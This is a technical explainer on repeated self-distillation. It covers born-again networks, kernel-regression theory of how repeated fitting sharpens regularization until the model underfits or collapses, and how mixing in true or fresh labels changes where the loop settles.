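# What Repeated Self-Distillation Does to Features, Capacity and Generalization

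## How self-distillation works and how the loop can be set up

Self-distillation means training a machine learning model on the outputs of another model with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement and number of adjustable parameters. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. A trained student can then act as the teacher for a new student, which makes the procedure a loop. Each pass through the loop is called a round.

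Self-distillation descends from knowledge distillation, a technique for compressing large networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a large one. An ordinary training label for a photograph names a single class, such as "BMW". A trained network assigns a probability to every possible class, and these probabilities together are called a soft label when used as a training target. Even the tiny probabilities carry information, because the network may rate "garbage truck" as very unlikely for a photograph of a BMW but still many times more likely than "carrot". On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors when trained on ordinary labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the soft labels of a larger network, which made 67.

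Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. Suppose a model classifies pictures as cat, dog or car. For a picture of a cat, the plain label (1, 0, 0) has an entropy of zero, a soft label of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) has about 0.54 bits, and an even split would have about 1.58 bits. Hinton and colleagues argued that high-entropy targets give a student more information per example than plain labels do.

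### One round in numbers

In the general form that Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, use, the student minimizes

(1 − ξ) × (error against the true labels) + ξ × (error against the teacher's outputs).

The mixing weight ξ sets how much the teacher's outputs count in the student's training target. At ξ = 1 the student trains on the teacher's outputs alone, which is pure distillation. At ξ = 0.5 the cat picture above gets the target (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), halfway between the plain label and the soft one.

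Suppose a model has to estimate a quantity whose true value is 6 from a single noisy measurement of 10. Training picks the estimate b that minimizes (b − 10)² + 0.25b². The first term pulls b towards the measurement, and the second, a penalty, pulls it towards zero. The minimum is at b = 10/1.25 = 8, and this fitted model becomes the teacher. In the first round of pure distillation, the student is trained on 8 instead of 10, with the same penalty, so its estimate is 8/1.25 = 6.4. The second round gives 5.12 and the third about 4.10. With ξ = 0.5, the first student would instead be trained on 9, the average of the measurement and the teacher's estimate, and its estimate would be 7.2.

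The penalty in this example is a form of regularization, which means any pressure in training towards simpler functions. Overfitting means reproducing noise in the training data along with the real pattern, so that a model does worse on new examples than on those it trained on. The teacher's estimate of 8 still includes some of the noise. Underfitting means being too simple to capture the real pattern, and by round three the estimate has fallen well below the true value of 6. The first student is the best model in the sequence, but this depends on the measurement having been too high. If the measurement had been 4, every round would have increased the error.

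Overfitting is easy to produce at a realistic scale. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, on a fixed stock of 200 million tokens. Repeating the same text lowered the error on unseen text at first and then raised it. Stronger regularization fixed this. For the most oversized models, the best penalty on large weights was over thirty times the usual strength.

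### Why a student can beat its teacher

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) noted in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* that the loop receives no new information about the task, yet the student often scores higher than the teacher on unseen data. This is puzzling because processing data cannot create information about their source, so one would expect a student trained on a teacher's outputs to match the teacher at best.

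Later work often returns to an experiment from *Born-Again Neural Networks*, in which Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier, then trained a new network of identical design on the first network's outputs, starting from different random weights. They repeated this for up to three generations. Their main test was CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The table gives test errors in per cent for four sizes of DenseNet, a type of image network.

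| Model | DenseNet-112-33 | DenseNet-90-60 | DenseNet-80-80 | DenseNet-80-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 18.25 | 17.69 | 17.16 | 16.87 |
| Generation 1 | 17.61 | 16.62 | 16.26 | 16.13 |
| Generation 2 | 17.22 | 16.44 | 16.30 | 16.13 |
| Generation 3 | 16.59 | 16.72 | 15.50 | – |
| Ensemble of two | 15.77 | 15.39 | 15.46 | 15.13 |
| Ensemble of three | 15.68 | 15.74 | 15.14 | 14.90 (with the teacher) |

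The sequence for the smallest network, DenseNet-112-33, is 18.25, 17.61, 17.22 and 16.59. It has become the standard illustration, and Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) open their slides for *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* with it. These figures are for single models, and the ensembles, which average the predictions of several generations, did better.

That sequence is the most regular of the four. In the other networks, the second or third generation sometimes failed to improve or did worse than the one before. Results also vary with the random seed. When Furlanello and colleagues trained another first-generation student of the smallest network from a different seed, its error was 16.95, compared with 17.61 for the first. That difference of 0.66 points is larger than any step in the sequence. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation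 in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) measured a typical spread of 0.1 to 0.4 points between seeds on CIFAR-100. The total fall of 1.66 points is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the individual steps after the first could well be. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten classes, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

Replications with better statistics support a gain from the first round but cast doubt on gains from later ones. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that students trained on a teacher's outputs scored 2.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points higher on CIFAR-10 than identical networks trained on labels. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, ran three rounds of self-distillation three times. With 80 per cent of the weight on the teacher, an 18-layer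 network went from 95.57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 95.80, then 95.58, then 95.62. With heavier distortion of the training images, accuracy rose slightly each round, from 97.15 to 97.44 per cent, but it fluctuated in most of their other settings. They also found that an ensemble of networks trained independently on the labels beat an ensemble of successive generations.

The effect also appears outside image classification. *Born-Again Neural Networks* reports gains for two small language models, but only when the training targets still included the true text. *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) reports a student that predicted the forces between atoms with about 10 per cent less error than a teacher of equal size when the weighting of the loss terms changed during training. Kim and colleagues trained a fresh 300-million-parameter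 language model on a mixture of real text and text sampled from a teacher of the same size. The student clearly outperformed both its teacher and the best model of that size they could train on the real text alone.

A student can outperform its teacher because it copies the teacher imperfectly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) pointed out that a student matching its teacher perfectly could not do better. On a simple digit task, with enough examples, the student chose the same answer as its teacher more than 99 per cent of the time and was no more accurate. On CIFAR-100, adding artificial images to the student's training set raised its agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. Any improvement must therefore come from differences between the two models, which raises the question of what makes those differences useful.

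The gains from self-distillation may come from regularization, as in the example with 10, 8 and 6.4, or from the student's fresh random start. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that a new network learns some image features its teacher missed, so the student works like a small ensemble of the two. Pham and colleagues object that accuracy should then keep rising as each generation adds features, which it did not do in most of their runs.

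### The choices that shape the loop

Born-again training is only one version of the loop, and results from one version often fail to carry over to another. The form of the targets matters a great deal. A classifier's full soft label can serve as the target with no extra computation. A language model cannot list its probabilities for every possible answer, so many loops sample a few answers and train on them as if they were correct. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems and trained the same model on the results without checking any of them. On a coding benchmark, the share of problems the model solved on its first try rose from 42.4 to 55.3 per cent. The sampling settings could also exclude improbable tokens, so the targets did not simply reproduce the model's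 own distribution.

The inputs can stay the same in every round or change. In the regression theory of Mobahi and colleagues and in born-again training, only the labels change. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the model write new problems each round and removes any that duplicate earlier ones. Dang and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear setting, reusing the original inputs does at least as well as having the teacher label new ones.

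A student can start from random weights or from its predecessor's weights. If it starts from random weights, it inherits only what it learns from the predecessor's outputs. Language models take too much compute to train from scratch each round, but they can restart from the same base model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a loop called ReST-EM that does this, whereas its forerunner, ReST, continues from the latest model.

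An anchor is information from outside the loop that stays fixed across rounds, such as true labels, human-written text or a frozen early model. Born-again image networks did slightly better without the true labels, but Kim and colleagues credit the real text in their mixture with preventing decline. *Spatial-OPSD* (2026) compares three schedules for updating the teacher of a model that answers questions about images. Replacing the teacher after every training step led to collapse, and a permanently frozen teacher stopped producing gains after the first round. The model kept improving only when the teacher stayed fixed within each round and was updated between rounds.

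Many loops filter the teacher's outputs before the student trains on them. *STaR* (2022) keeps the model's worked solutions that reach the known correct answer. For problems the model fails, it gives the model the answer and prompts it for reasoning that leads there. Papers disagree on whether a loop needs a filter. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on unfiltered outputs can hurt performance, in contrast to the coding result of Zhang and colleagues, and that having the model check its own answers can turn the decline into a gain.

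Finally, the teacher may have context that the student lacks. In one variant of *LoOPSD* (2026), the teacher's prompt includes an instruction to reason concisely, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without it. Such context is called privileged information, and it can also be a worked solution or an error message.

The combinations differ widely in practice, as five of the loops above show.

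| Loop | Targets | Inputs | Student starts from | Anchor | Filter | Extra context for teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobahi and colleagues | predicted values | same every round | a new fit | none | none | no |
| Furlanello and colleagues | soft labels | same every round | new random weights | none, or true labels | none | no |
| Kim and colleagues (one round) | sampled text | text generated without a prompt | new random weights | real text | none | no |
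| Zhang and colleagues (one round) | sampled answers | fixed set of problems | existing weights | none | removes only empty and one-line answers | no |
| *On-Policy Self-Training* | token-by-token targets | new problems each round | existing weights | none | the model's own check | yes |

### Four sources of change

Underneath these choices, four things can make a student differ systematically from its teacher, and each behaves differently when the loop repeats.

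Regularization causes shrinkage. In the example above, each fit kept 80 per cent of its target, so about 41 per cent (0.8⁴) of the original measurement remained after the teacher's fit and three pure rounds. Shrinkage happens without randomness and continues even with perfect soft labels. Kernel regression theory predicts which patterns vanish first.

Training the student on a finite sample of the teacher's outputs, instead of the teacher's full distribution, introduces noise. If the teacher gives a rare answer a probability of 2 per cent and the student trains on 50 samples, there is a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the answer never appears. The student may then hardly produce it when it becomes the next teacher. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) describes the long-run danger as a build-up of errors and a gradual loss of low-probability content. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024)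 call this process model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

A filter selects which of the model's answers the student trains on. If 40 per cent of the answers are right and the filter passes only those, the student trains only on correct answers. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) points out that the filter defines the next round's training distribution, and reports gains that accumulate over rounds when a strict automatic test runs the generated code. Such a test adds information from outside the model. A model that grades its own answers gets no outside information, and its grading mistakes enter the training data along with its good judgments.

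The teacher's context adds information more directly. A copy of the model with the solution in its prompt assigns different probabilities from a copy without it, and training moves the second copy towards the first. On-policy self-distillation applies this training to each token of answers the student has written. The original puzzle hardly arises here, because the context can contain facts the model could not have produced alone.

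## How repeated fitting strengthens regularization until the model underfits

In the one-number example, every fit kept 80 per cent of its target. A model that fits many labels at once keeps most of the patterns it fits easily and loses much of the patterns it fits with difficulty. Mobahi and colleagues derived the effect of this unevenness when a model trains repeatedly on its own predictions and uses the true labels only in the first fit.

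### How one fit treats different patterns

The derivation concerns kernel regression, a method for fitting a smooth function to data. There are K training examples, each with an input x and a numerical label y. The fitted function f minimizes

(1/K) × Σ (f(x) − y)² + c × R(f).

The first term is the mean squared error on the labels. R(f) measures how complicated the function is, for example by adding up its squared curvature, so wiggly functions get a larger penalty than straight ones. The number c sets the strength of this penalty. As c approaches zero, the function passes through every label, noise included.

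Each penalty of this kind has a matching kernel, a function g(x, x′) that measures how closely the fitted values at two inputs move together. The best f is a weighted sum of K copies of the kernel, one centred on each training input, so the search over all possible functions reduces to finding K weights. If the matrix G holds the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, divided by K, then the predictions at those inputs are

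G(G + cI)⁻¹y,

where y is the list of labels and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there are two training examples, and the kernel equals 1 between each input and itself and 0.8 between the two inputs, so they are close neighbours. Their labels are 3 and 1, which have an average of 2 and deviate from it by 1. G multiplies the average by 0.9 and the deviation by 0.1. With c = 0.1, the fit keeps 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90 per cent of the average and 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 50 per cent of the deviation. The predictions are 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 and 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3. A second fit, trained on these predictions, gives 1.87 and 1.37. After five fits the predictions are 1.21 and 1.15, which keep 59 per cent of the original average but only about 3 per cent of the difference between the labels.

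The same split works for any number of examples. The K labels separate into K independent patterns, the eigendirections of G, and each has an eigenvalue d that measures how easily the model fits it. One fit multiplies the part of the labels that lies in an eigendirection by the shrinkage factor

d/(d + c).

The factor is close to 1 when d is much larger than c, so the fit keeps almost all of the pattern, and close to 0 when d is much smaller than c, so the fit removes almost all of it. A penalty on curvature gives large eigenvalues to broad, gentle patterns and small ones to jagged patterns. Noise usually has a large jagged component, so a single regularized fit can remove noise and leave most of the signal.

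### Ten light fits and one heavy fit

Pure self-distillation changes only the labels, so G and its eigendirections stay the same in every round, and the shrinkage factors of successive fits multiply. With a fixed penalty, the share of an eigendirection that remains after n fits is (d/(d + c))ⁿ. This argument depends on reusing the inputs, and *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) treats loops with fresh inputs as a separate case.

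The table follows three eigendirections with c = 0.1. The ten fits are the teacher's fit and nine rounds of self-distillation. The last column shows a single fit with a larger penalty, about 1.59, which shrinks the middle direction as much as the ten fits do.

| Eigenvalue d | One fit, c = 0.1 | Five fits, c = 0.1 | Ten fits, c = 0.1 | One fit, c ≈ 1.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.905 | 0.863 |
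| 1 | 0.909 | 0.621 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.059 |

Ten lightly regularized fits keep more of the strong direction than one heavily regularized fit, but about a sixtieth as much of the weak direction. Repeated fitting therefore separates easy patterns from difficult ones more sharply than a stronger penalty can.

Repeated fitting increases the ratio between the shares kept of the strong and weak directions without limit. In a single fit, this ratio can't exceed the ratio of their eigenvalues, which is 100 here, and it comes close to 100 only when c is so large that almost nothing remains in any direction. With c = 0.1, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.98 with every fit and passes 100 at the seventh. As the fits continue, every other direction becomes negligible relative to the one with the largest eigenvalue. Power iteration uses the same effect to isolate a matrix's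 dominant eigenvector by multiplying a vector by the matrix many times.

Mobahi and colleagues describe the result as a loss of basis functions. The fitted function is a sum of K basis functions, one for each eigendirection, weighted by the shares in the table. The effective number of basis functions is the number whose weights are still large enough to matter. With a cutoff of 1 per cent, that number is two out of three after ten light fits and all three after the single heavy fit. The loss is relative because, with a fixed penalty, no weight reaches exactly zero.

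Early stopping is a more familiar way to regularize a model, and it also leaves the training labels imperfectly fitted. Mobahi and colleagues define it in their theory as one fit with a larger permitted error, which means a larger c, so it has the same limit as any other single fit. They also call it the opposite of sparsification, which overstates the case. In the example, raising c from 0.1 to 1.59 does sparsify, increasing the ratio between the strong and weak shares from 2 to nearly 15, though this is far less than the ratio of 927 that ten fits produce.

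### When another fit helps

Whether a sharper cut improves predictions depends on where the real pattern lies. Suppose the labels contain a true signal of size 2 in the strong direction, 1 in the middle direction and 0 in the weak one, and that each direction also contains noise with a variance of 0.25. If a share a of a direction survives, its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² × (signal)² + a² × 0.25.

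The first part is the signal the model has lost, and the second is the noise it has kept. Summed over the three directions, the error is 0.75 with no regularization. It falls to 0.52 after one fit, 0.46 after two and 0.45 after three. Then it rises, slowly at first, and reaches 0.66 after ten.

The middle direction does best after two fits and the strong one after six. The weak one contains only noise, so it improves with every fit. All three must go through the same number of rounds, and the model starts to underfit when another round does more harm by removing signal in some directions than good by removing noise in others.

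In this example, a single fit with a well-chosen penalty (c ≈ 0.35) does almost as well as the best number of repeated fits, with an error of 0.455 compared with 0.446. Most of the benefit of repetition comes from stronger regularization, which the first fit lacked. The sharper cut adds little, though it would add more if the weak directions carried more noise. Results are more favourable for loops that keep the true labels in the mixture. Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, prove that such a loop can approach the best error available to any method that rescales eigendirections. Dang and colleagues prove for ridge regression that the loop's error never rises if every round uses the best mixing weight.

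### What a fixed error tolerance changes

So far c has stayed the same in every round. Mobahi and colleagues instead fix an error tolerance ε, and each fit finds the simplest function whose mean squared error on its current labels is at most ε. They do this because people who train large networks can usually choose the training error at which to stop but have no direct way of knowing which c it corresponds to.

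With a fixed tolerance, the penalty has to rise from round to round. Each fit shrinks the labels, but the allowed absolute error stays the same, so the next fit can simplify more. If the labels start with a strength of 1 in each of the same three eigendirections, setting ε to about 0.086 makes the first penalty equal to 0.1. The table shows the share of the original labels that remains after each fit.

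| Fit | Penalty c | d = 10 | d = 1 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.945 | 0.616 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 2.84 | 0.736 | 0.161 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 19.3 | 0.251 | 0.008 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | no finite value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By the fifth fit, the mean squared label has dropped below ε. The zero function now meets the tolerance, and no function is simpler, so the fit returns it. Mobahi and colleagues call this collapse. Every later round trains on zero labels and returns the zero function again. If the penalty had instead been fixed at 0.1, four fits would have left shares of 0.961, 0.683 and 0.063, which would have kept falling geometrically without reaching zero.

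Collapse always comes after finitely many rounds. As long as the labels are too large for the zero function to meet the tolerance, c stays above a positive minimum, so every fit removes at least a fixed fraction of what is left. The condition for a fit that has not collapsed is

‖y‖ > √(Kε),

where ‖y‖ is the length of the label vector, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared labels. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the loop can run for at least

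(‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ

rounds before this condition fails. Here y₀ stands for the original labels, K for the number of training examples, ε for the tolerance and κ for the largest eigenvalue of G divided by the smallest.

The guarantee is very loose. In the example, ‖y₀‖/√(Kε) is 3.4 and κ is 100, so the formula guarantees only 0.02 of a round, but the loop completes three rounds after the teacher's fit. For the formula to guarantee ten rounds with the same κ, ε would have to be about a millionth of the mean squared label.

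The bound is conservative mostly because it divides by κ, and a short argument avoids that division. Each fit ends with a mean squared error of exactly ε, so the new labels lie at a distance of √(Kε) from the old ones. The label vector cannot shrink by more than this distance in one fit. Whatever the eigenvalues are, it therefore keeps enough length for fitting to continue for at least N rounds, where N is the largest whole number below ‖y₀‖/√(Kε) − 1. In the example, N is two, much closer to the actual three. The constant step length also explains why the loop with a fixed tolerance reaches zero, whereas the loop with a fixed penalty, which removes a constant proportion each round, only approaches it.

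Mobahi and colleagues also prove that weak directions fall behind at a geometric rate in this loop. Write r for ‖y₀‖/√(Kε), and let d_k be the larger and d_j the smaller of two eigenvalues. After t fits, the surviving share of direction k divided by that of direction j is at least

[(r − 1 + d_min/d_j) / (r − 1 + d_min/d_k)]ᵗ,

where d_min is the smallest eigenvalue of all. The expression in brackets is greater than 1, so the bound grows with every fit. The true ratio grows faster, because the bound uses the lowest penalty that the first fit could have had and the real penalty keeps rising.

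### Why exact interpolation changes nothing

A smaller ε weakens the regularization in each fit but allows more fits before collapse. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the additional fits more than compensate, because the sharpness they can guarantee by the end of the guaranteed rounds increases as ε falls. They recommend training close to interpolation, where a model reproduces its labels exactly, if the aim is to use few basis functions. The proof gives little information about the size of this effect. As ε goes to zero, the guaranteed ratio between neighbouring directions approaches a limit that cannot exceed e^(1/κ) and is only about 1.001 for the three eigenvalues above.

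The effect vanishes at ε = 0, because the penalty c is then zero and the shrinkage factor d/(d + c) is 1 in every direction. The teacher reproduces the original labels, so the student trains on those same labels and every round yields the same function. Repetition can amplify regularization only if the first fit is regularized. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues made the same point about classifiers.

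### Why a falling complexity bound does not promise a falling error

Mobahi and colleagues show that several rounds of fitting produce the same function as one ordinary fit with an altered kernel, which has the same eigendirections but a smaller eigenvalue along each. For example, ten fits with c = 0.1 and eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 0.1 match a single fit with the same c and eigenvalues of about 0.96, 0.063 and 0.0001.

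Standard results in learning theory bound how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data after a single fit. One such bound is proportional to the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues, which measures how flexible the model is. In the example, this square root falls from 3.33 to 1.01 over the ten fits. It falls in every round, for any data.

Test error may not fall as the bound shrinks, because the bound limits only the gap between training and test error. Training error, measured against the original labels, rises as the loop discards more of them. The zero function is the extreme case. It has learned nothing from the training data, so its gap is as small as possible, but its error equals the entire signal. In the noise example above, the expected error grew after the third fit even though the bound kept shrinking.

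### The sine curve

Mobahi and colleagues illustrate the rise and fall with 11 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. The true curve is one full period of a sine wave, and the labels have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the wave's amplitude. The penalty is the total squared curvature, and the function must equal zero at both ends. With this penalty, a pattern that oscillates twice as fast has an eigenvalue about 16 times smaller.

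Four fits succeed, one by the teacher and three in rounds of self-distillation, and then the solution collapses. The figure shows the curve improving at first and flattening later, while the weights of the basis functions thin out, starting with the smallest. Its caption gives a tolerance of 0.04, but the published code uses 0.045, which must be the right value for the labels the code lists. The function has to be zero at the two ends, where the noisy labels are 0.38 and 0.56, and these two errors alone produce a mean squared error of 0.042, which exceeds the caption's tolerance.

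Calculated from the listed labels at the 11 inputs, the mean squared error against the true sine curve is about 0.14 for the teacher, 0.06 after one round of self-distillation, 0.11 after two and 0.28 after three. The zero function that follows has an error of 0.45. The first round more than halves the teacher's error, but by the third round the error is twice the teacher's and the student's curve has less than a quarter of the true wave's height.

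### Image classifiers over many rounds

Earlier studies of image networks had run only a few rounds of self-distillation. Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, long enough to look for a decline, and believed they were the first to observe one. They mainly used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, and repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with VGG-16, which has a different design. Each student started from new random weights and trained only on its teacher's soft labels. Each curve is the average of ten complete chains of teachers and students.

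Training accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose at first and then declined. This pattern matches the regression theory. Each network trained for up to 64,000 steps with the same mild penalty on large weights, so the loop resembled the fixed-penalty version more than the fixed-tolerance one. This resemblance is consistent with accuracy declining gradually instead of collapsing suddenly.

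The pattern also appeared with cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, although the theory covers only squared error. Two other observations fit the theory less well. In kernel regression, the error on the original labels can only rise from round to round, because every direction shrinks. The networks' training loss on the original labels fell at first and rose later. Mobahi and colleagues take the early fall as a sign of regularization, but shrinking a fixed set of directions cannot produce it. They also trained students on only the teacher's top class for each image. The teachers fitted their training data so closely that few labels changed, yet the students improved. Mobahi and colleagues call this result surprising and do not explain it.

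An experiment compared self-distillation with early stopping by recording the training loss at the end of each round, then training fresh ResNet-50 networks on the true labels of CIFAR-10 and stopping each group when it reached one of the recorded losses. If self-distillation worked merely by fitting the labels less closely, the two sets of networks should have had similar test accuracy, but their accuracy differed with both squared error and cross-entropy. This supports the claim that the two methods regularize differently, but it does not test the theory's explanation directly, because the theory deals with the simplest function at a given error and does not cover networks stopped partway through training.

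### How far the wide-network argument carries

The neural tangent kernel links kernel regression to neural networks. It is computed from how a network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. When a network is extremely wide and trains in small steps on squared error, its weights barely move from their starting values, and the function it learns matches the result of kernel regression with this kernel. The kernel and its eigendirections stay fixed during training, so the derivation above would apply almost unchanged to such a network.

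One gap in the argument is that the basic version of this result has no penalty. With c = 0, self-distillation does nothing, as in the case of exact interpolation, so an infinitely wide network trained to zero error on its own predictions would not change. The regularization must come from something else. Mobahi and colleagues note that practical uses of the kernel often add a penalty for numerical stability, and their own networks had one on the weights.

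Real networks such as ResNet-50 also depart from the limit because they have finite width and their internal features change during training. Their kernels therefore change too, so there is no fixed list of eigendirections for the loop to shrink. Mobahi and colleagues list settings in which the approximation holds better, including very large widths and certain ways of scaling the weights, and present their analysis of ordinary networks as a source of insight rather than a faithful model. The analysis gives a good reason to expect a rise followed by a fall, but no way to calculate which round will be best for a particular network.

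Measurements on trained networks suggest that the extra regularization does not always build up. Pham and colleagues used the second derivatives of the loss to measure the flatness of the solutions that networks reach, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Flatter solutions often generalize better. The first student's solution was flatter than its teacher's, but later students only fluctuated around the first student's level. This does not contradict the theorem, since flatness is not the same as the number of basis functions, but it agrees with their finding that accuracy mostly failed to rise after the first round. The compounding that Mobahi and colleagues prove for fixed kernels may be too weak to see over two or three rounds in a network with a light penalty, and may take ten rounds to show.

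### Self-distillation as a regularizer for language models

Language models tend to overfit when they are trained on little text, and self-distillation can help. *Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining* (ICML 2026) compares it with other regularizers at eight levels of data scarcity and two model sizes. Self-distillation did better than ordinary training when there were fewer than about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that the 2022 Chinchilla experiments recommended. It also did better than weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and an exponential moving average, which smooths the weights over training.

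The study recommends using larger models, which learn more from each token even though they can overfit more. It also recommends training on the teacher's probabilities without raising the temperature, a common step that spreads them more evenly over the possible tokens. Both recommendations fit the view of self-distillation as a regularizer, because a larger model has more overfitting to remove and the teacher's ordinary predictions already provide the smoothing.

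One round can have a large effect, as an experiment by Kim and colleagues shows. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, about a thirtieth of the Chinchilla recommendation for that size, and measured the loss on unseen text, where lower is better. The teacher had a loss of 3.71, and the best model of that size they could train with carefully tuned weight decay reached 3.57. The student reached 3.44, close to the 3.43 they predicted for an infinitely large model trained with well-tuned weight decay.

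A student that beats the best-tuned penalty is consistent with the mathematics above, where repeated fitting shrinks patterns in a way that no single penalty can. But it is weak evidence for that explanation, because the advantage over a well-tuned penalty was small in the three-direction example. Kim and colleagues prefer Allen-Zhu and Li's ensemble explanation. Without real text in its training mixture, the student scored 4.07, much worse than its teacher.

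## What changes when the true labels stay in the loop

Kim and colleagues' student model beat its teacher only when real text stayed in the training mixture. Regression theory shows why keeping real data matters. When the mixing weight ξ on the teacher's predictions is positive but below 1, the original labels keep some weight in every round. The predictions then settle above zero, unlike when the student trains only on the teacher's predictions (ξ = 1).

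### Where a loop with a fixed weight settles

Write a for the shrinkage factor d/(d + c) of an eigendirection, and s for the share of it that remains in the teacher's predictions. The student's target contains ξs + (1 − ξ) of the original pattern, and the fit keeps a fraction a of that:

next s = a × (ξs + 1 − ξ).

Every round multiplies the distance between s and its resting value by ξa, which is less than 1, so the share converges. Setting the next s equal to s gives a(1 − ξ)/(1 − ξa), and putting d/(d + c) back in for a turns this into

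s = d / (d + c/(1 − ξ)).

This is the shrinkage factor of a single ordinary fit with penalty c/(1 − ξ). With c = 0.1 and ξ = 0.9, the penalty is 1. The table continues the example with three eigendirections.

| Eigenvalue d | Teacher | Nine pure rounds | Nine rounds, ξ = 0.9 | Infinitely many rounds, ξ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.938 | 0.909 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.386 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
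| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, proved this limit for kernel ridge regression, the kind of penalized kernel fit described above. The limiting penalty is λ/α, where α is the weight on the true labels. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, the penalty is again 1, so their theorem gives the last column exactly.

With the true labels in the loop, the gap between strong and weak directions also no longer has to widen in every round. In the example, the ratio between the strongest and weakest shares rises from 2 to 10.3 by the ninth round, then falls back towards 10.

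A single fit with a heavier penalty can therefore achieve anything that an endless loop with a fixed weight between 0 and 1 can. The loop helps if the original penalty was too light. With the earlier signal sizes of 2, 1 and 0 and a noise variance of 0.25, the teacher's expected error was 0.523. At ξ = 0.9, the error falls to 0.448 after two rounds, then climbs and levels off at 0.554, slightly worse than the teacher. The pure loop's error climbs to 5, which is the whole signal. At ξ ≈ 0.71, the loop settles at 0.455, the best error that any single penalty can reach.

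Borup and Andersen illustrate the difference with a noisy sine curve similar to the one Mobahi and colleagues used. With a quarter of the weight on the true labels, the fitted curve changed much less from round to round than in the pure loop, and the loop usually came close to its limit in fewer than ten rounds. When they chose the best weight separately for each round, the curve barely changed after the first round.

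### Fresh labels and added noise

So far the loop has reused one set of true labels and added no noise to the teacher's predictions. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur, 2025) changes both conditions. Each round uses a new measurement of every label, with new noise, and adds noise to the teacher's predictions, as sampling from a model would. The paper studies models with more adjustable coefficients than training examples.

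The simplest case is exact interpolation, with no penalty to shrink the targets. Let w = 1 − ξ be the weight on the real labels, σ² the variance of the noise in one set of labels, and V the variance that noise has caused in the teacher's predictions at the training inputs. The student's variance is then

w²σ² + (1 − w)²(V + σ²),

and repeating the step leads to the steady level

V = σ² × (w² + (1 − w)²) / (w(2 − w)).

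At w = 1 the model uses only the newest real labels, and V equals σ². As w approaches 0, noise accumulates and V grows without limit. V is lowest at w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it equals 0.618σ². Garg and colleagues prove that this weight also minimizes the error on new data for a broad class of input distributions. A teacher weight of ξ = 0.9, which did little damage in the earlier loop, would raise V to 4.3σ² here.

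The mixture beats fresh labels alone because the previous model carries information from earlier measurements. The gain comes from new data entering the loop, and a learner that could store and average all the old labels would do even better. Garg and colleagues argue that storage limits, deletion rules or drift in the data can make that impossible. For ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared size of its coefficients, they find that the best w is at least one half in each of the settings they solve.

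*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) obtains the same golden-ratio weight for models with few parameters, and generalizes it to unequal amounts of data. If k is the number of real samples divided by the number of synthetic ones, the best weight on the real samples is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2.

With ten synthetic samples for every real one, w is about 0.27, or three times the real samples' share of the data. The same work finds that estimation errors explode when the loop uses only synthetic data.

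### Noisy labels and weights above 1

These analyses keep ξ between 0 and 1, the range in which people usually tune it. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, dropped this restriction for a single round of ridge regression. The share of an eigendirection that survives the teacher's fit and one such round is

a × (1 − ξ(1 − a)).

Raising ξ lowers every share, proportionally more in the weak directions. This reduces variance, the error due to noise in the labels, but increases bias, the error due to lost signal. The best ξ rises with label noise, and Das and Sanghavi prove that it exceeds 1 when the noise is large enough.

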